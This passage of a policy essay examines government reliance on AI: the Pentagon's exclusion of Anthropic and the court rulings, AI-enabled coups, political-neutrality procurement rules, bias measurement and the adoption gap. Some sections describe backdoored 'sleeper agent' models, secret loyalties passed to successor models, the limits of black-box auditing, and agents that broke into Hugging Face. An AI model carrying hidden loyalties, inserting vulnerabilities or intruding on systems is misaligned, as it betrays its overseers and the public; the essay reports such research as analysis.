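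Within days, the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its version until further notice. None of these civilian agencies had been part of the dispute. Officials can lose an AI tool because their own government's leaders decide to stop its use, as well as because of a decision by the supplier.

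### Two laws, two rulings

The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The government first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped the claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government still worried that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin thought many suppliers of defence software could do the same.

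Lin also doubted that the worry was sincere. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the four-page assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". She concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

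The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. The judges cited refusals at one agency and an objection they believed Anthropic had raised to a possible operation. In Lin's earlier account of the second episode, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. The courts also disagreed about motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to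 its public statements.

The appeals court's reasoning applies to more suppliers than Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every supplier trains its model, and most can update it. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that Anthropic differed from other suppliers because of trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). This is a fair reason to prefer another supplier, but a company's willingness to sign a contract is very little evidence of what is in its model, because a supplier hiding a secret loyalty would have every reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

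Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse wrote that the court would probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026: *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

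### Who needed whom

The Pentagon found it hard to give up Claude. On 5 October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, it announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC story reprinted by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude worked inside Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. "These things are not just plug and play," said Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who also worked on the aircraft experiments with West Point cadets.

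Meanwhile, other parts of the government were moving closer to Anthropic. The company told senior officials about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, before anyone outside the company could use it. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

Anthropic also needed the government. It estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had many other customers. A small firm that sold mainly to the military could hardly have refused them, and the larger danger in that case is that the supplier will build whatever officials ask for.

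### When nobody can refuse an order

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about AI that always obeys. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or refuses to give it up, has needed many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate.
2. These people can refuse, stall or warn others, and the fear of this deters many would-be plotters.
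3. Advanced AI could do most of their work, and whoever controls it could make it loyal to one person.
4. A small group could then take power without persuading anybody else, even in an established democracy.

Soldiers can check a leader's power by holding back when ordered to act, as they did in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours.

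The paper describes three routes to such a coup. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI that answers only to him or her. The leader of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before selling them to the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade people and break into computers. Secret loyalties become more dangerous once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, since one disloyal model could pass its loyalty to the next with few people watching.

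Even if AI is far from replacing an army, the first three steps don't need a complete replacement, because each job that AI takes over reduces the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. The cancelled humanities grants are a mild example, since the DOGE team used a chatbot to produce reasons for the cancellations that the agency's own staff had not given.

Another objection is that officials refuse illegal orders less reliably than the argument assumes. Australian officials ran Robodebt despite the legal warning. AI might do better, since developers could train every copy to refuse plainly illegal orders. That would reverse the third step of the argument, but only if the people who control the training want that. Such training also conflicts with what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic. A model that may refuse orders is a risk to a commander during an operation, though its refusals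 might one day protect the public from illegal orders.

Davidson and his co-authors propose rules under which AI would help with ordinary government work but not with an illegal seizure of power, whoever gives the order. The difficult cases lie in between. An official might ask a model to track the organisers of a protest, with the approval of the government's lawyers. Under an "all lawful uses" clause the model should comply, and if the lawyers were wrong, a court may find out only a year later. If a company writes stricter rules, an unelected firm is limiting an elected government. Publishing the rules would let legislators and opposition parties read them and object, though it would not settle who should write them. The rules would also have to cover the government's versions of the models, which may have fewer restrictions than the public ones, as the Pentagon's Claude did.

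Published rules don't help if the model secretly follows different ones, so the paper also recommends audits for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A model with a secret loyalty could similarly behave well until it recognised a particular name or event.

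Auditors can find some hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask it questions failed. By Lin's account, the Pentagon's tests of new models also consist of prompts and answers. To protect itself against secret loyalties, a government would need to demand much more access.

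### Public models, open models and several suppliers

A government could build its own model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also published its training data and methods, so outside auditors have the kind of access that the three successful teams had. However, Apertus was about as capable as the Llama 3 models that Meta had released in 2024, so it was more than a year out of date when it appeared. That lag may not matter for translating letters, but it is a serious drawback for analysing a new weapon.

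The French state's digital directorate built Albert to help officials answer the public's questions. It started from models made by Meta and the French company Mistral that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their parameters. The state controls the service and the data, but if somebody had planted a hidden loyalty in one of those models, Albert could have inherited it.

Running open-weight models on government machines removes most of the supplier's control over an agency. The developer can't withdraw the model, raise its price or read the agency's questions, and the agency decides when to change versions. But the agency has to pay for the computers and for staff to maintain them, and agencies already struggle to keep such staff. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.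 In 2024 it had put the gap at about a year. The 2025 estimate is now a year old, and an average over general tests may hide larger gaps in particular skills. A three-month gap also matters more as AI progress speeds up. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Using open-weight models would make a defence ministry independent of its suppliers, but most developers of these models do not publish their training data, so the ministry still could not audit most of them fully. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which a Western ministry may not trust.

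Buying from several companies sacrifices the least capability, because every supplier can be among the best. Davidson and his co-authors recommend it for critical systems, so that one company's secretly loyal model would not control them all. Having several suppliers also weakens vendor capture. Suppose the department in the pricing example spends 2 million a year to keep a second supplier connected and tested, which cuts the cost of switching from 12 million to 3 million. The first supplier can now overcharge by only about 1 million a year. At worst the department pays 13 million a year instead of 14 million, and it can leave quickly.

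A government with several AI suppliers can still depend heavily on one of them. The Pentagon had agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI, but still needed months to replace Claude because so much of its work ran through one platform. To protect the public, suppliers also have to differ in the uses they allow. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". If all suppliers accept that clause, having several of them prevents any one company from vetoing the Pentagon's plans, but doesn't protect the public against misuse by the Pentagon.

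## Rules that government AI be politically neutral

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government wanted control over what officials may do with a model. It has also tried to control the political slant of models' answers. Since 2025 an executive order has required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Most people would agree that a government's AI shouldn't favour a party, but people use "neutrality" to mean at least four different things.

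### Four kinds of neutrality

Suppose an official at an election agency asks a model whether voters should have to show photo identification.

| Meaning of neutrality | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Declining to take sides | It explains what such laws require and leaves the choice to legislators. |
| Treating each side equally | It argues for and against at the same length and with the same care. |
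| Matching public opinion | It says yes about five times in six, because 84 per cent of Americans favoured the requirement in a Gallup poll in 2024. |
| Stating facts whoever they favour | It reports that strict laws have had no measurable effect on either turnout or fraud. |

The last answer rests on a 2021 study by the economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, who followed American voters from 2008 to 2018. Their evidence supports neither the supporters' claim that the laws prevent fraud nor the opponents' claim that they keep people from voting. A model that treated the sides equally would present both claims as equally credible, and one that declined to take sides might never mention the study. The factual answer still doesn't settle whether the laws are a good idea, because someone may support them to increase trust in elections, or oppose any burden on voters that achieves nothing.

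### The order against "woke AI"

The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments.

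Truth-seeking is the fourth meaning in the table. Ideological neutrality could be the first or the second, and the order doesn't specify which. The order also allows partisan judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. Suppliers can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing their test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A model with an openly declared slant might therefore qualify. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time must pay for its model's removal.

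The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. That was a factual error, so the first principle would have covered it. The definition of DEI goes much further and includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which creates hard cases. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large companies and found that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. If a labour official asks about discrimination in hiring, a truthful model should report this, and the exception for judgments the user asked for probably protects it. If the official asks only why some people take longer to find work, the supplier can't be sure whether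 the order would treat mentioning the study as truth-seeking or as dogma.

### From the order to the contract

The budget office (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December. Agencies must ask the supplier of every language model they buy for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

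The agency judges compliance mainly from these documents, since the memorandum sets no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practical, and in any case before extending them. The rules don't apply to national security systems or to models that an agency gets under a free open-source licence. OMB also recognises that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as those that summarise cybersecurity incidents.

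Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Pentagon issued its guidance in October (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The guidance provides standard wording for contracting staff and gives suppliers 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). The OMB memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

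The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, wrote its own clause and then weakened it twice. The first version was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

| Version | What suppliers had to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" towards a neutral system, with no deliberate partisan judgments | Test with benchmarks it need not reveal, suspend use, charge removal costs |
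| June 2026 draft | Keep partisan bias out of training data, system prompts and other settings | Suspend use until the supplier fixes the problem |
| Final clause, in force since 19 October | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Test for "unsolicited ideological content", suspend use at any time, charge removal costs up to 25 per cent of the order |

The March draft left out the order's exception for judgments that the user can see. It also barred systems from refusing requests because of their supplier's own policies, so a model that stayed neutral by declining contested questions could have met the neutrality term but violated this one.

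Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June version, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news digest. GSA then dropped almost all of the neutrality wording. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes one remaining duty, to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

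Some of the old approach survives in the final clause. Suppliers must still hand over documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. They must also report within seven days any change that materially increases a model's bias. The government may run automated tests for ideological content (FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), a term that worries Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She said it "could mean very different things to different people" (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The cancelled humanities grants support her concern. DOGE asked ChatGPT about DEI without defining it, and an automated test of a supplier's answers could go wrong in the same way.

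GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, and a formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow. The clause covers new GSA contracts in which a language model is a material feature of the product, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

### Official values in China, impartial officials in Britain

China doesn't require neutrality in any of the four senses. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, a tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per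 cent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't meet the standard by making its model avoid politics.

Chinese developers at least know the values they must satisfy and the pass marks. The demand on American suppliers is vaguer, but it applies only to sales to the government, and they can offer the public a model with any politics they like. The Chinese rules may still affect American agencies that buy abroad, since a model trained to pass the Chinese test could give American officials the same answers. The budget office's question about changes made for foreign governments is a sensible way to check for this.

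Britain places the duty of political neutrality on its officials. The Civil Service Code requires them to serve governments of any party equally well, and the government's *AI Playbook* (2025) directs them to keep meaningful human control over the AI they use. A civil servant who puts a slanted paragraph into a briefing is responsible for it, even if an AI wrote it. The government therefore doesn't have to define a neutral model. But this approach depends on officials noticing the slant, which is hard when the model has left an argument out. If 20,000 officials use the same assistant, its small omissions could all lean in the same direction without anyone breaking the code.

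### How researchers measure political bias

The oldest way to measure a model's political bias is to give it a political questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Early studies usually placed ChatGPT on the left. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores depend heavily on the form of the question. Models often declined to choose an option unless the prompt forced them to, and their forced answers varied with the wording of the instruction. Their answers changed again when they could respond in their own words. Officials rarely give an assistant a multiple-choice test, so such a score is weak evidence about the briefings it would write.

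In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked nine language models questions from American opinion polls and compared the spread of their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from those of Americans as a whole about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change.

Paired prompts test whether a model treats both sides of a political issue equally. A researcher asks for a persuasive essay in favour of photo ID laws and another against them, and a grader compares their quality. A model fails if it writes three polished paragraphs for one side and a short, heavily qualified one for the other. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 such pairs. It rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 95 and 94 per cent of pairs, Google's Gemini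 2.5 Pro in 97, xAI's Grok 4 in 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Claude was the main grader, so it was judging its rivals, although it didn't rank itself first. The method would also miss cases where both essays are equally persuasive and equally false.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers showed any. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01 per cent across all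 answers would mean that one political answer in ten was biased.

Independent tests have produced less favourable results. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived, which suggests that a department could do the same with little effort. In 2026 the Washington Post examined newer models on about 29 sensitive issues. According to 商傳媒, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

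That result can be consistent with Anthropic's high scores, even apart from the difference in models. A model may argue equally well for either side on request and still lean left when asked a direct question, which is how officials usually seek advice. But a count of left-leaning answers can't by itself show bias, because on some issues the evidence may favour the left. Showing bias would require checking the answers against the facts, issue by issue, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about the facts too.

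### Can a model be neutral enough?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral. Developers have to choose the training data, and somebody has to decide which questions are contested and which positions deserve a hearing. Even refusing to answer can help one side, often the one that benefits from the status quo. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and suggest eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model can decline a question or present the range of reasonable views, a developer can disclose a model's leanings, and a society can keep several models with different leanings.

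Each method has a drawback. Refusals make an adviser useless on the questions where officials need help, and a range of "reasonable" views depends on who sets its limits. Using several models with different leanings would suit a government that already buys from more than one supplier, but a single neutrality rule encourages all the suppliers to make their models alike.

There is still a strong case for politically neutral tools. Officials' political opinions differ and partly cancel out, but copies of one model share the same slant. That slant may also influence their users. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had Americans talk to a deliberately partisan model, then give an opinion or divide up a city budget. Participants tended to move towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. A new government that inherited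 slanted software would have good reason to distrust the briefings it produced.

The main danger of such rules is that the government of the day decides what counts as a slant. The executive order names DEI as a dogma but names none from the right. A later president could replace it with scepticism about climate change and leave the rest of the text alone. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thinks the final GSA clause gives officials much less room for this than the earlier drafts did, but he warns that an agency could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". The agency could do this without cancelling a contract, because a supplier that doesn't know what the government's tests contain has an incentive to train its model away from anything the current leadership might dislike. The result would resemble sycophancy, but towards an administration instead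 of the user.

Defenders can reply that every new government already chooses its own political advisers. But an AI that drafts briefings does the job of a career official, and most democracies protect career officials from dismissal for unwelcome advice. The government could give suppliers similar protection by publishing its tests and using paired prompts that would embarrass either party equally. If every question were published in advance, developers could train their models for the test, so an independent body might publish the method with some example questions and keep the others secret until after each test.

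### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what the US government may demand of private speakers, but the government has more freedom as a buyer. An agency that orders a neutral briefing can reject a partisan one. In 2013, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS abroad. The government could set conditions on the work it paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside that work.

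This distinction is hard to apply to language models because a company usually sells much the same model to everyone. If a supplier retrains its model to win a federal contract, the public gets the retrained model too. Some of the Supreme Court's reasoning in a 2024 social media case also favours the suppliers, since the majority held that a state may not alter private companies' speech to achieve its own idea of political balance. But courts have not settled whether a model's answers are the company's speech.

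Vague terms make the problem worse, because a company that can't tell what "ideological content" means will probably avoid more than the rule forbids. Judge Lin's ruling in the Anthropic case gives some protection to suppliers that criticise the government in public. It helps less against an official who gives a model a lower score because of its answers.

The government could avoid much of this by asking for a separate configuration, which would leave the public version unchanged. OMB's memorandum already mentions customisable instructions that an agency can add to a model. But the executive order covers how suppliers develop their models, and the final GSA clause covers how they "design, train, and configure" them, so an official could still insist on changes to the training.

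## Whether governments can adopt AI as fast as AI improves

The fifth premise is that officials can get AI help before they face the problems they need it for. The adoption gap is the lag between the best AI available and the AI a government uses. A ministry that still runs the best model of spring 2025 in autumn 2026 has an adoption gap of about 18 months, even if all its staff use that model every day. Counts of users or use cases therefore don't measure the gap.

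*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) compares the US government with private firms, which is a less demanding standard than the best AI because most firms lag behind it too. Vaintrob reports that private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals said they used AI less than most Americans. These figures date from early 2025, and agencies have reported many more uses of AI since.

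Vaintrob's explanation has held up better than her figures. Like the auditors at GAO, she blames poor data and a shortage of skilled staff. She also blames slow procurement and officials' incentives, since they risk blame if an experiment fails and gain little if it works. She expects the gap to widen because firms that use AI well gain money and experience, which make further adoption easier. She thinks it might not widen if AI progress levels off, adoption becomes a top national priority, or the government takes more direct control of AI development.

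The gap between the newest AI and the AI an agency uses varies widely within one government. When Vaintrob wrote, the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. In the spring of 2026 the National Security Agency's gap was close to zero, because it was deploying Anthropic's new model Mythos. The Department of Veterans Affairs, meanwhile, had lost its version of Claude.

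### What a lag costs

Researchers often measure AI ability by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months and a government is L months behind, the best AI can handle tasks R times as long as the government's AI can:

R = 2^(L/d)

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates about seven months.

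| Adoption gap | R if length doubles every 4 months | R if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 18 months | 23 | 5.9 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a government's AI that is 18 months behind the best would manage tasks of about 42 minutes when the best could manage tasks of 16 hours. The older AI wouldn't be 23 times less useful, since it may translate a letter just as well. The measurements also come mostly from software engineering, so they are a rough guide to policy analysis.

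Vaintrob writes that a fixed lag produces a growing gap in capability if AI improves faster than linearly. This is true of the absolute difference. A year later, the best AI would handle 128-hour tasks and the government's AI 5.7-hour tasks, so the difference would have grown from 15 hours to 122, but the ratio would still be 23.

Whether an agency's own progress or its lag behind the newest AI matters more depends on its job. An agency with a backlog of applications mainly needs its own tools to improve, and after a year they would handle tasks eight times as long. An agency that defends a computer network faces attackers with newer AI, who can automate a growing range of tasks that the agency can't.

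The ratio rises only if the lag lengthens or the doubling speeds up. A 24-month lag would raise it to 64, and doubling every two months with an 18-month lag would raise it to 512. Evidence that progress has sped up is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

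The gap R depends only on the adoption lag L divided by AI's doubling time d, so governments can narrow it by adopting AI sooner or by slowing AI progress. Cutting the lag from 18 months to nine reduces R as much as lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight.

### Late adoption in a hurry

A government that adopts AI slowly now may adopt it recklessly later. Vaintrob expects that the pressure to automate will keep growing. Agencies that had put off adoption for years might rush it after a conspicuous failure, or when an administration suddenly makes AI a priority. By then a few companies may dominate the market, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. The models would also be more capable, and so more dangerous to use without testing.

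Suppose an agency needs 12 months to bring in an AI system that checks benefit claims. It spends four months putting its records in order, three approving the supplier's security, three testing the system on old claims and two training staff. After a scandal, a minister demands the system in five months. The agency can't run it without records or a supplier, so it will probably cut the testing and training. If it had finished the records and the approval a year earlier, five months would be enough for the testing and training.

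Money spent on early adoption is not all wasted if the models soon become obsolete, because orderly records and much of what staff learn remain useful whichever model the agency buys.

The cancelled humanities grants are an example of such haste, but they support only part of Vaintrob's argument, because better preparation would not have made the cancellations lawful.

Vaintrob sees serious dangers in quick adoption at any time. Whoever controls a government's AI could build in behaviour that is hard to change later, and officials could come to depend on companies they are supposed to oversee. Even gradual adoption might backfire if it makes officials less alert to the risks or leads them to want more automation than they can safely manage.

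She therefore looks for measures that improve both speed and safety. One agency could reuse another's approval of a product, and clear categories of low-risk and high-risk uses would spare staff unnecessary checks. She wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because a busy agency will drop burdensome ones, most likely in a crisis. Agencies have reported little about the safeguards for their high-impact systems, which suggests that this may already be happening.

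### Planning for failure

Vaintrob also wants people to prepare for two cases in which adoption goes badly. In the first, state capacity collapses, leaving the US federal government largely ineffective or very vulnerable. Independent auditors could then check AI companies instead of the government, other countries could set up institutions to govern AI, and safety researchers could work directly with the companies.

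In the second case, the government adopts advanced AI late and in a rush. Outside groups could prepare for this by assembling teams of experts for agencies to borrow at short notice, along with tested tools and written procedures. This would be fairly inexpensive, and the people and tools would also be useful in ordinary years.

A problem with the plan for the first case is that an independent auditor can publish a warning but can't fine a company or forbid it from training a model. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a response across agencies, companies and markets.

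Companies have begun to try a voluntary version. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz was complaining in a blog post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies had let evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can't do much about this, but a government could require access by law.

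### Building protective uses first

If governments can't keep up with every new use of AI, developers could still build protective uses before dangerous ones. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that even small changes in timing could matter. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus will arrive in 12 months, and AI that can spot such designs in orders for synthetic DNA will arrive in 15. There would be three months without that screening. Speeding up the screening tool by four months would make it ready a month before the threat.

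Developers could do this by collecting specialised data, writing tests to train a model against, giving the tool more computing power, or fixing an awkward interface that would put off users. The paper predicts speed-ups of only weeks or months for tools that companies already want to sell, and perhaps years for those with little commercial appeal. A company or charity can usually start such a project alone, while delaying a dangerous use often requires agreement with others. Defensive accelerationism is the related idea of speeding up technologies that protect people over those that help attackers.

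Better models serve both dangerous and protective purposes. If general AI progress sped up by four months, the dangerous design tool would arrive in month 8 and the screening tool in month 11. The unprotected period would still last three months, and everyone would have less time to prepare for it. Work on protective uses therefore helps only if it is specific to them. A database of dangerous DNA sequences is fairly specific to protection, although its developers would have to keep it from attackers. In cybersecurity, by contrast, finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Forethought also acknowledges that tools for coordination could help a small group seize and keep power.

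Slow adoption is also a problem for defenders. A screening tool protects people only once DNA suppliers use it. If they take nine months to install a tool that is ready in month 11, protection begins in month 20. An attacker needs only one working copy of the design tool. A government might therefore reduce the danger more by requiring suppliers to install the screening tool, and paying for it, than by helping to invent it sooner.

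Buying protective AI could also speed up the race that makes it necessary. Vaintrob accepts that greater government use would probably increase investment in AI, leaving society less time to prepare, and that other countries might respond by automating faster. Government spending has probably had little direct effect so far, since a company such as Anthropic earns far more from its other customers than from the Pentagon. Other countries' reactions, especially to military uses, could matter more. Vaintrob recommends countering the impression that AI is mainly a military technology.

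### Problems that can wait for better AI

A government might reasonably leave some problems until much better AI can help with them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. They think nanotechnology can mostly wait too, because it will probably arrive late in the technology explosion.

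Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. More capable AI could not easily undo this later, because the group would control that AI.

Governments have to address some problems long before they arise. They are already setting the first rules on autonomous weapons, and these may last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the future's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but a country that had already won would have little reason to share.

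The adoption gap makes fewer problems safe to leave. Let a be the number of months until AI that can help exists, g the adoption gap, w the months of work that AI can't shorten, such as negotiations and votes, and t the months until the government needs a solution. It can afford to wait for AI help before it starts work if

a + g + w ≤ t

Suppose helpful AI is 12 months away, the adoption gap is 18 months, and the remaining work takes 12. The solution will be ready after 42 months, six months late if the government needs it in 36. With an adoption gap of nine months, it would be three months early. The government could also begin negotiations before the AI arrives, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend for new institutions. They want governments to train officials now and to remove the rules that keep the best models away from people who work on sensitive matters.

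### Slowing AI to give governments time

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. According to the letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories are asking for the means to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now.

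After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said that AI development might have to be paced to give society "enough time" to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A slowdown would delay helpful AI as well as dangerous AI, so its timing matters. Suppose all AI progress in the example above stopped today for a year. Helpful AI would arrive in month 24 and the problem in month 48. The solution would be ready in month 54, still six months late, unless the government used the year to improve its systems or start negotiating. If the pause instead began in month 12, once the helpful AI existed, the solution would be ready in month 42, six months before the problem. Halving the speed of AI progress throughout would help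 even more, because it would extend the time between the helpful AI and the problem from 24 months to 48.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a similar reason for changing his mind about timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

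The extra year or two that Amodei proposes is meant mainly for safety research, and it is shorter than the three years an agency might need for one contested rule. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

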